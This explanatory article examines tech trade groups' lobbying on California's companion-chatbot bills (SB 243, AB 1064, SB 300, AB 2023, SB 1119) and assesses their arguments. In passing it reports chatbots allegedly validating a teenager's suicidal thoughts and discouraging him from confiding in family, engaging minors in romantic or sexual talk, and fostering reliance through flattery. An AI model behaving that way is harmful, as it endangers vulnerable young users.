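# Tech industry trade groups and state bills on companion chatbots

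## The trade groups and the bills

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds continuing, human-like conversations and can meet some of its user's social needs, as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Since 2025, many American state legislatures have debated bills on these products, mostly to protect minors. The bills impose duties on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. Four trade groups are involved in the debate: TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The debate has centered on California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed one such law in 2025 and a much longer one in 2026.

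### The four groups

TechNet represents technology companies and their executives, and it lobbies in Congress and state capitals. It opposed AB 1064, the strictest of California's 2025 proposals, and has written to legislators about the 2026 bills jointly and on its own.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington trade group for internet, computing and telecommunications companies. It has signed letters in California with the other groups.

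Chamber of Progress presents itself as a center-left voice for the technology industry. Its corporate members include Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both are general-purpose chatbots and are not sold mainly as companions.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers across the state's economy, not just technology companies. It led the industry coalition on SB 1119, which became the 2026 law.

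Trade groups do much of their lobbying through joint letters to the committee that is about to hear a bill. Committee staff then print extracts in the bill analysis, a briefing for lawmakers. TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA sent a joint letter on SB 300, a 2026 bill, and staff reproduced it in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026). That analysis does not list Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Groups can also testify at hearings, buy advertisements and ask the governor to veto a bill that has passed. Member companies sometimes take their own positions. For example, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

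### Formal positions on a bill

An organization records its position on a bill by writing to the committee. It can support or oppose the bill outright, or attach a condition. A group whose position is "support if amended" withholds its endorsement until the bill's author changes the text, while a group whose position is "oppose unless amended" offers to drop its opposition in return for specified changes. A group that gets enough of what it asked for may then go neutral, which removes it from the list of opponents without adding it to the supporters.

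Groups took both conditional positions on SB 1119 when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it in July 2026. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), lists the CalChamber coalition as opposed unless amended. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy would support the bill if lawmakers made it stronger. Readers can learn little from the label alone about how far apart the sides are, since the changes a group wants may affect only a few words or may remove the core of the bill.

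### The 2025 bills: SB 243 and AB 1064

Two teenagers' suicides are part of the background to all of these bills. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and a wrongful death suit followed in federal court in Orlando that October. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) recounts the case at length. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

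Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, about seven months before the Raine suit. ("SB" marks a bill that starts in the state Senate, "AB" one that starts in the Assembly.) The Assembly passed it 59–1 on September 10, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 33–3 the next day, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (*CA SB243*, 2025). Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

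The law turns on a definition. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Three carve-outs, or exemptions, follow:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and similar work;
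- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm;
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses.

Some of the duties protect every user. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and publish the details. From July 2027, it must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of those referrals.

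Other duties apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. The word "knows" sets the law's knowledge standard, which is how sure an operator must be of a user's age before these duties begin. The operator must tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against certain sexual content. SB 243 also contains a private right of action, so an injured person can sue without waiting for a public official to act. A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

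AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have restricted whether minors could have a companion chatbot at all, while SB 243 sets rules for operators when a minor uses one. The version of AB 1064 that reached the governor would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, including encouraging self-harm or violence. Foreseeability depends on what a company could have expected its product to do.

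An earlier version, from May 2025, also covered AI systems that gave children social scores or collected their biometric data, and it set civil penalties of $25,000 per violation. The Senate narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and what the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) calls "the most egregiously harmful behaviors". Both chambers passed the narrower text. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, hours after signing SB 243, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

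### The 2026 bills: SB 300, AB 2023 and SB 1119

SB 300 was a short follow-up to SB 243. It began in 2025 as a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest, but in January 2026 Padilla replaced its contents with two edits to his own law. One tightened the clause on sexual material, and the other concerned the knowledge standard. In the text on GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), another bill-tracking page, the operative clause requires "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. The official digest above it instead describes "constructive knowledge", which would also cover operators that should have known. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the bill for having a constructive knowledge standard, but that standard was not in the operative text.

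The Senate passed SB 300 by 38–0 on January 26, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). The bill then cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee 13–0 in August. At Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's request, it was moved on August 30 to the inactive file, which holds bills the chamber does not plan to vote on. It never received an Assembly floor vote and died when the two-year session ended.

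The larger effort of 2026 grew out of a ballot measure. Early in the year, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a chatbot law to voters. Child safety advocates and other civil society groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors halted it. On February 17, Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2023 and Padilla introduced SB 1119, parallel bills based on the measure's framework.

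AB 2023 would have required operators to verify users' ages or else apply specified protections to everyone, and to assess the risks their chatbots posed to children. The Assembly passed it 66–8 on May 26, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). It also cleared its Senate committees, but on August 30 it went to the inactive file. Padilla, a principal coauthor of the bill, requested the move, as CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) records. The move was not a defeat for Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, the bill's authors, because they had also signed on to SB 1119 and carried that bill through with Padilla.

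SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0 in May. After months of negotiation and two rounds of floor amendments in August, the Assembly approved it 64–4 on August 31, and the Senate agreed to the final version 39–0 the same day. Newsom signed it on September 10 along with a dozen other bills on children's online safety. Its formal name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer relies on what an operator knows about a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the age will come largely from a signal that operating systems and app stores pass on. An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out has to do little else besides publish how it does so.

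Operators that admit children have far more duties, most of which start on July 1, 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires them to complete a documented risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to provide default settings that only a parent can change. These settings turn off push notifications and, with some latitude for users aged 16 and over, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They also limit a single session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

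The law also requires third-party audits of operators' compliance. The first is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that comes later, and further audits follow every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children, or parents acting for them, can sue over breaches of duties that include the crisis protocol, the default settings and the rules on harmful replies, but only for actual harm. A purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. There is no minimum award, whereas SB 243 sets one of $1,000 per violation.

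*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a second law amending SB 243 on the same day, and describes SB 1119's revisions as more substantial. The second law was neither SB 300 nor AB 2023, since both had stalled eleven days earlier.

### Sexual and romantic exchanges with minors

All of these bills respond in part to chatbots that engaged in sexual or romantic talk with teenagers. Their wording on such talk differs more than one would expect from their shared purpose.

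| Bill | Rule on sexual or romantic exchanges with minors | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | For known minors, "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from "producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or telling the minor outright to take part in such conduct | Signed October 13, 2025 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbot for children if it is foreseeably capable of "engaging in sexually explicit interactions with the child" | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
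| SB 300 | For known minors, a duty to "prevent" the chatbot from "producing or facilitating the exchange of material of sexually explicit conduct"; keeps SB 243's clause on direct statements | Inactive file, August 30, 2026 |
| AB 2023 | No rule of its own became law; SB 1119 carried the subject forward | Inactive file, August 30, 2026 |
| SB 1119 | "Reasonable measures" to prevent "engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user", depicting anyone engaging in either, or "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" | Signed September 10, 2026 |

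SB 243's clause covers only images and cases where a chatbot tells a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It does not cover romance, and on its face it leaves out most written role-play. SB 300 would have closed much of that gap by deleting the word "visual". It would also have deleted "institute reasonable measures", making operators responsible for the result and not just for their precautions. AB 1064 addressed written sexual exchanges by barring companies from offering children any product foreseeably capable of them.

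SB 1119 returns to the "reasonable measures" standard and is the first bill in this series to become law with an express rule on romance. It also bars chatbots from claiming a special understanding of the child based on a unique relationship, and from encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Its rule on sexual content replaces "sexually explicit conduct" with "obscene matter", a term from the state penal code. Obscenity covers words as well as pictures, but it is harder to establish because it excludes material with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A sexual conversation that is not obscene might still breach the romance clause, depending on how the chatbot presents itself.

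SB 1119 removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the clause on sexual material, on January 1, 2027, but its replacement rules do not start until July 1. Under SB 1119's text, neither law's clause on sexual exchanges with minors will be in force for the first half of 2027. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of every age, will remain in force throughout.

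## Which chatbots are covered, and whether minors would lose access

The trade groups complained mainly that the 2025 bills, though meant for companion apps, also covered ChatGPT. They raised this objection to both SB 243 and AB 1064, but coverage mattered much more under AB 1064, which might have forced operators to turn minors away.

### SB 243's definition

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reprints a July 2025 letter to the Assembly from a coalition led by TechNet. The groups wrote that general-purpose models are "significantly less likely to cause confusion about whether it is a bot". On that view, regularly reminding ChatGPT's users that it is a bot would tell them something they already knew. The groups also argued that a company could not tell from the bill whether its product was a companion. For example, it might not know whether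 a mock job interview meets a user's social needs, or whether a model that can look up earlier queries has a relationship with the user.

CCIA (2025) said everyday tools for tutoring and customer service were also at risk. At a hearing a week later, TechNet's Robert Boykin said the definition would cover Google's Gemini and perhaps educational software, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). He also said TechNet completely agreed with the bill's intent.

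Some of these arguments were weak. The draft that CCIA criticized already exempted bots used only for customer service. Both groups also said that a 2018 law, SB 1001, required bots to identify themselves. But that law applies to bots that deceive people to promote a sale or sway a vote, so it has little to do with teenagers confiding in chatbots.

The committee's staff replied that the bill was more about emotional attachment than deception, and that people form attachments to general-purpose chatbots too. They cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. They defined "social needs" as the psychologist Abraham Maslow did, as the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family. Under that definition, a mock interview would not count as meeting a social need. This reading is sensible, but nothing in the bill required a court to adopt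 it.

The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), kept "capable of meeting a user's social needs" as the main test of whether a chatbot is covered. Signs of that capability include "anthropomorphic features" and the ability "to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

A role-play app where a teenager talks to an invented boyfriend every evening meets every part of this definition. The video game exemption would not apply, because it covers only characters that cannot talk about anything outside the game.

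Because the definition uses the word "capable", it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker built it for. ChatGPT holds fluent conversations and can remember earlier ones, and some users have treated it as a friend or lover. The exemption for productivity tools does not exclude ChatGPT, since it applies to a bot "used only for" such work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concluded that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered.

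The customer service exemption covers a shop's help bot even if it greets customers by name and remembers last week's complaint. The shop could lose that exemption if it let the bot chat about a customer's divorce. Tutoring software is a less clear case because no exemption mentions education. A tutoring bot that has a personality and remembers past conversations might qualify as a companion, so Boykin's worry about educational products had some basis.

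The groups were therefore right that SB 243 covers general-purpose chatbots. Senator Padilla confirmed this in a letter to colleagues published by the California State Senate (2025), writing that the bill deliberately included models that people regularly use as companions even though nobody markets them that way. His example was Adam Raine, who had started using ChatGPT for homework. Padilla also quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". The Raine case is a strong objection to a definition based on marketing, which would have left out the product that his parents blame for his death.

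### How AB 1064 could have become a ban

AB 1064's final definition was narrower. The California Legislature's text defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering past interactions and preferences to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on matters personal to the user. It exempted customer service systems and tools designed solely for research or technical assistance.

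In a letter to Newsom, CCIA (2025), CalChamber, TechNet and two other associations asked for a veto and said the definition still covered most chatbots. They argued that a bot that asks whether a user needs anything would count as "emotion-based" because a desire is an emotion, which was a stretch. Their better example was a bot that prompts a child to write in a journal about their mental state, as therapists often recommend. There was again no real dispute that the definition covered ChatGPT. The staff analysis in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) confirmed that it "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships", including the version of ChatGPT that Raine used.

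The groups' prediction of a ban followed from what the bill then required:

1. An operator could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. A chatbot that had never done any of them would still fail if its operator could foresee that it might.
2. A generative model composes each reply afresh, and children can phrase a request in endless ways. Testing can show that bad replies are rare, but it cannot show that the model will never produce one.
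3. Operators could hardly call such a reply unforeseeable. The bill's own findings recorded that safeguards weaken in long conversations, and OpenAI had conceded the same.
4. Precautions were no defense. SB 243 asks for "reasonable measures" against sexual content, while AB 1064 had no equivalent phrase, and violations carried large penalties.
5. The safest course for a cautious company would then be to keep minors out, or to give them a product that fell outside the definition.

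Some of the six prohibitions were also difficult to apply. One barred a chatbot from putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The CCIA-led coalition asked what ChatGPT should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Read literally, the rule would bar the chatbot from telling the seven-year-old that Santa is real. The coalition also pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage a user with an eating disorder that the chatbot had no information about.

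The bill's supporters described it as a safety standard. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong, in an interview for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025), that chatbots released to children should be "safe by design". Common Sense Media likewise said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that companies would have had to meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. Neither explained how a company could prove that a generative model had met an absolute standard. A court might have resolved this by reading "foreseeably" to excuse replies that no reasonable company would expect, but the bill was vetoed, so no court considered the question.

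The bill's text only partly supports the groups' prediction that minors would probably lose all access to "personalized chatbots and general purpose AI models." The fear was reasonable for personalized chatbots as companies sold them in 2025. But a product had to have all three features to count as a companion, so an operator could have turned off memory or unprompted emotional questions for users under 18 and kept the rest. CCIA acknowledged in its own letter that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" would escape the first part of the definition. Many translation tools and simple tutors would not have met the definition even without changes. Most likely, teenagers would have had a version of ChatGPT with fewer features, and some companies would have left the teenage market rather than accept the risk.

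### Education, innovation and the advertising campaign

In public, the groups talked more about classrooms than about the bills' definitions. TechNet began advertising against AB 1064 in September 2025 and spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads, according to Lima-Strong's review of Meta's ad library. In the ads, TechNet warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and that "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future". The American Innovators Network, a newer coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 on California political ads in three months. More than two dozen of its ads attacked AB 1064.

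Common Sense Media called the opposition "a relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lima-Strong found smaller sums. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000. Each total covers many bills. The figures omit the third quarter, when lobbying probably peaked, and technology companies' own spending.

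In an August 2025 op-ed for the Times of San Diego, Chamber of Progress chief executive Adam Kovacevich argued that AB 1064 could prohibit AI that detects dangerous drops in a diabetic child's blood sugar, tutoring for teenagers who cannot afford SAT classes, and software that spots early signs of dyslexia. He asked whether the bill's therapy clause would cover a meditation app or a mood tracker that a child uses with a therapist. By contrast, he called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable".

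Kovacevich exaggerated when he said AB 1064 covered any AI that minors might use. But the August draft did reach some biometric systems, so his medical examples were fair until the Senate narrowed the bill in September. TechNet still repeated the medical point in October, praising the veto for saving "potentially life-saving medical treatments". Its mention of crisis response was easier to defend, because the final bill still restricted chatbots that offered children therapy without a professional's supervision.

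The economic argument was weaker still. In an August letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and again in the veto request, the CCIA-led coalition estimated that AB 1064 could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. It based this range on forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15%, and applied those percentages to the state's $266 billion in annual taxes. The bill would therefore have to eliminate nearly all the revenue California might gain from AI to cause a loss that large, but a law about children's use of companion chatbots would leave most business uses of AI unaffected. The coalition also gave a lower estimate of $44 million a year if companies moved 2,000 AI jobs out of the state, but offered no evidence that any company planned to do so.

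### The free speech argument

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that video games are protected speech and that the state had not shown they cause children to behave violently. The trade groups saw AB 1064 as a repeat of that law. They argued that minors have a First Amendment right to receive information, and that this right is stronger for 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the bill treated the same as small children. In CCIA's *Floor Alert*, which opposed an earlier draft, the groups said the bill rested on "evidence-free moral concerns".

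The comparison with *Brown* partly helps the trade groups, since courts are likely to apply their strictest review to a law that keeps minors from lawful conversation because of its content. But *Brown* concerned finished works by human authors, and in 2025 courts had not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech in the same sense. "Evidence-free" also described the final bill poorly, since its findings cited the Setzer and Raine lawsuits, though the claims in those lawsuits had not been proven.

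Recent court rulings were mixed. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) noted that in June 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, while a federal judge had just struck down two California laws on AI deepfakes. Outside the industry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed even SB 243. The Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes the group's argument that a mandatory suicide protocol regulates speech by its content.

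### Newsom's veto

Newsom based his veto of AB 1064 on access and education, and his message did not mention the First Amendment. He called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" and supported the bill's goal, but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that they cannot learn this if the law keeps them from using it.

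As Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Newsom's argument was close to the trade groups' case. It was more careful, however, because CCIA had said that the bill "effectively BANS" minors from general-purpose AI, while Newsom said only that it might. He did not discuss whether companies could have offered teenagers a version without the companion features, which would have met much of his concern about education. Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that he had sided with "Big Tech".

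Newsom's message also overstated SB 243's requirements. He wrote that it requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, but he left out the limits on that duty.

### Sexual content

In the veto request, the signatories criticized AB 1064's definition of a companion, its foreseeability test and its effect on access, but not its clause on sexual interactions. None of the four groups argued that chatbots should be free to have sexual conversations with children.

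The trade groups addressed sexual content directly in January 2026, when Padilla proposed tightening SB 243's rule through SB 300. TechNet (2026), joined by CalChamber and CCIA, said it shared his commitment to protecting minors but objected to the wording. The groups argued that without SB 243's "reasonable measures" standard, a company could be liable for a single failure however careful it had been. They also called the phrase "facilitating the exchange" of such material vague. That criticism was fair, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) repeats the phrase without explaining what it would add to a ban on producing the material.

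The trade groups were less persuasive in claiming that there were "no clear gaps" for SB 300 to fill. Written sexual role-play was one gap, and their letter never discussed how SB 300 would close it, by deleting the word "visual". The committee had a recent example in a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Lawmakers could have deleted "visual" and kept "reasonable measures", which would have met the groups' main objection.

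In the *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), CalChamber and CCIA welcomed the bill's approach of letting minors use AI with added protections. They said its limits on chatbots' replies were unclear and that, for example, a ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child might cover general wellness tips. They did not specifically object to limits on sexual content.

The trade groups' objections to limits on minors' access went beyond the bills' wording. Better drafting would not have answered the claim that the First Amendment protects teenagers' conversations with chatbots, or TechNet's view that SB 243 should not cover general-purpose models. In the August 2025 letter on AB 1064, CCIA (2025) and its co-signers asked for a customer service exemption "at a minimum", because "the premise of this bill remains flawed". TechNet signed that letter, but when it welcomed the veto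 two months later, it said that it "shares the goal of AB 1064".

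## Liability, compliance costs and differing state laws

AB 2023 and SB 1119 both let minors keep using chatbots, so in 2026 the trade groups argued less about access and more about lawsuits and costs. Their fullest argument is the California Chamber of Commerce's June 8 letter, *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026). CCIA and three other associations signed it, but TechNet and Chamber of Progress did not. AB 2023 stalled that August, but most of the letter's objections also applied to the parallel bill, SB 1119.

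### Predicting emotional harm

AB 2023 required operators to assess and reduce the risk of several "covered harms". The coalition found most of these acceptable, such as financial loss, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, because companies already know the law on those subjects. But it objected to "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child".

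A company can identify a financial loss, but emotional harm depends on how a hypothetical child would react to a chatbot's reply, and the bill counted everyone under 18 as a child. The coalition added that children differ in resilience and in the support they have at home. The bill also didn't explain how to distinguish severe harm from the ordinary loneliness or embarrassment of childhood. The coalition asked lawmakers to drop the emotional harm category or add objective criteria.

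Negligence law already relies on standards like this one. Courts ask whether a defendant took reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and no statute lists every careless act in advance. California courts also treat emotional distress as serious if an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported SB 1119, wanted the bill to define "negligent" and "intentional" violations. In response, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already uses both terms widely.

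But the coalition was right that AB 2023 set a harder test than negligence law does. In a negligence case, a jury starts with an injury to a particular person and works backward. AB 2023 required companies to predict how a very large number of children would react, and prosecutors could seek penalties even if no child had been harmed.

SB 1119 as enacted keeps the disputed phrase, but mainly to describe what operators must assess and guard against. The text on CalMatters (2026) requires a child who sues for damages over emotional harm to show "serious emotional distress", a term California judges already know.

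The coalition also gave two examples of harmless replies that might fall under AB 2023's list of forbidden chatbot conduct, which is separate from its definition of harm. In the first, a student tells a school chatbot that she is anxious, and it suggests journaling, exercise or mindfulness. The coalition feared this might count as an attempt to "diagnose or treat" her. That is unlikely, since a teacher who gave the same advice would not be practicing medicine.

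The chatbot message "I'm here if you want to keep talking" might comfort a child who has had a bad day, or it might keep a child talking who has just said it is bedtime. AB 2023 restricted replies that encouraged continued engagement, and because the same words can serve either purpose, a company cannot apply such a rule by banning particular words. SB 1119's final wording targets "discouraging the child from taking breaks", which fits only the bedtime case. But it also targets "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", which the message might do in either case. Operators need only take "reasonable measures" against such replies, so one bad reply would not necessarily break the law.

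AB 2023 also used the term "excessively sycophantic" for chatbots that keep users engaged by validating their wishes, to the point of impairing their judgment. The coalition called the term pejorative and suggested "excessively preference-driven engagement", which few parents would understand. Its objection about personalization was stronger, because many useful products respond to a user's preferences and the bill gave no test for when that impairs someone's judgment. SB 1119 refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is still a matter of opinion but easier to check in a transcript.

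### Penalties and private suits

AB 2023 had the same maximum penalties that later became law in SB 1119, including $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. The bill also required operators to remind children "periodically" that they were talking to an AI system, and it counted each missed reminder as a separate violation. It did not define "periodically".

Suppose that a software fault keeps one reminder from reaching 1,000 children, and a court finds the operator negligent:

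- One missed reminder: 1,000 children × $5,000 = $5 million.
- Three missed reminders each: 1,000 children × 3 × $5,000 = $15 million.

These figures illustrate the maximum exposure. Prosecutors would have to bring the case, and the court could set a much lower penalty. But the bill also allowed punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any child had been harmed. The coalition had good reason to call the bill "excessively punitive" for a fault of this kind.

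It went too far in suggesting that every message sent after an overdue reminder might be a separate violation. According to Judiciary Committee staff, SB 1119, which then had the same rule, counted each missed reminder as one violation, regardless of how many messages followed.

The groups had objected to private suits since 2025. In CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), they predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would stretch a law about a new technology beyond its purpose. Supporters of the 2026 bills saw such suits as a way to hold companies accountable. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted SB 1119 to go further and copy a New York proposal. Under that proposal, if a child did something self-destructive that a chatbot had encouraged, courts would presume the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise.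 The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's staff warned that the presumption might appear to bias the courts toward one side, and the enacted law has no such presumption.

California's two laws differ considerably in their remedies:

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties for public prosecutors to seek | None specified | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
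| Who can sue privately | Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf |
| Damages in a private suit | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages only |
| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes |

Under SB 1119, the software fault could still cost an operator $5 million in public penalties. The final text no longer makes each missed reminder a separate violation, so a court would have to decide whether three missed reminders count as three violations or one. The text also does not list punitive damages as a remedy. The 1,000 children could sue over the missed reminder only if it had actually harmed them.

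SB 1119 gives prosecutors more power than SB 243 did but makes it harder for families to recover money for a minor breach. It does not limit claims under other laws, so parents can still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

### Audits and risk assessments

The coalition argued that too few firms are qualified to audit AI systems. It pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to commission regular audits. The coalition's April letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2026), said that companies had spent "millions of dollars" on outside fees and that each audit ended just as the next had to begin. The American Innovators Network, the start-up coalition that had advertised against AB 1064, said that large platforms could afford these auditors but most start-ups could not even get access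 to them.

Europe's experience is weak evidence about start-ups, because the EU requires audits only of services with at least 45 million monthly users there. The coalition did not name a company that had spent millions or give a source for the figure, and by June it referred only to "significant costs".

Neither letter estimated what an audit or a risk assessment would cost an operator in California. The state's fiscal analysis, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), covers only public costs. It describes the attorney general's costs as "significant" for writing regulations and "major" for publishing annual reports, but gives no figures. Staff did not know how many operators were in the state, though they cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide. CCIA's large figures in 2025 were for lost tax revenue, not compliance costs. Audits will certainly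 cost money, but the groups never showed that the cost would be unreasonable.

SB 1119 exempts small developers from audits until 2032, based on their revenue. This addresses much of the complaint about the effect on those companies, although they must still carry out risk assessments.

The coalition's argument about standards was stronger. It said auditors would have to judge matters on which researchers disagree, such as emotional harm and sycophancy, and that two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The enacted law mostly avoids this problem by having auditors examine whether a company has set up and followed policies that meet the law's requirements. For example, an auditor can check whether a company tests its chatbot for romantic replies to children, and what it does when a test fails, without judging how much distress a reply would cause.

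California has also passed laws that the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The first audits under SB 1119 are not due until 2029, so it is too early to know whether auditors will apply the standards consistently.

The groups were also right to worry about confidential data. AB 2023 would have let the attorney general share specific information from audits with "qualified researchers", defined as anyone who met one of three criteria. These included an academic or nonprofit affiliation and a promise to follow ethical standards. Read literally, the definition could have covered a competitor's consultant who made that promise. Researchers would have had to accept confidentiality terms, but the definition was still too loose. Under SB 1119, the attorney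 general can obtain an audit report "for cause" and must keep it confidential, while the operator publishes a high-level summary.

As an alternative, the coalition proposed requiring audits only after credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations. That would cost less but give up much of the benefit of auditing, which is to find faults before they hurt anyone.

The coalition objected to a risk assessment provision that would require companies to mitigate "any child safety risk". It argued that almost any risk looks foreseeable after a tragedy, so companies would face liability for failing to predict it. This overstated the duty, because the parallel text of SB 1119 defined a child safety risk as a "reasonably foreseeable" one and required only measures that "reasonably mitigate" it. The California Catholic Conference, which supported SB 1119, called it prudent to identify and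 reduce such risks before harm occurs. The coalition itself wrote that companies "routinely conduct internal risk assessments".

Some of the coalition's narrower criticisms were sound. AB 2023 required assessments to include data from actual use, even for a chatbot that nobody had used yet. It also required a new assessment every year, whether or not the product had changed. The coalition wanted new assessments only after a material change, and SB 1119 as enacted follows that approach.

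### Knowledge standards and age checks

SB 243's duties toward minors apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor. This spares adults from age checks but gives companies little reason to find out how old their users are. A constructive knowledge standard, which also covers what an operator should have known, gives companies more reason to check ages but leaves them unsure how much checking the law requires.

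The trade groups argued in 2025 that stricter standards would harm privacy. In their August letter on AB 1064, CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber said that because some children will foreseeably lie about their age, a company liable for foreseeable harm would have to check every user's age, including adults', or keep its chatbot out of California. They also objected to a clause against "knowingly or recklessly" training AI on children's personal information. They gave the example of a parent who asks for a birthday poem and includes a ten-year-old son's date of birth, and argued that a company that trained its model on such requests would have to search them for details about children.

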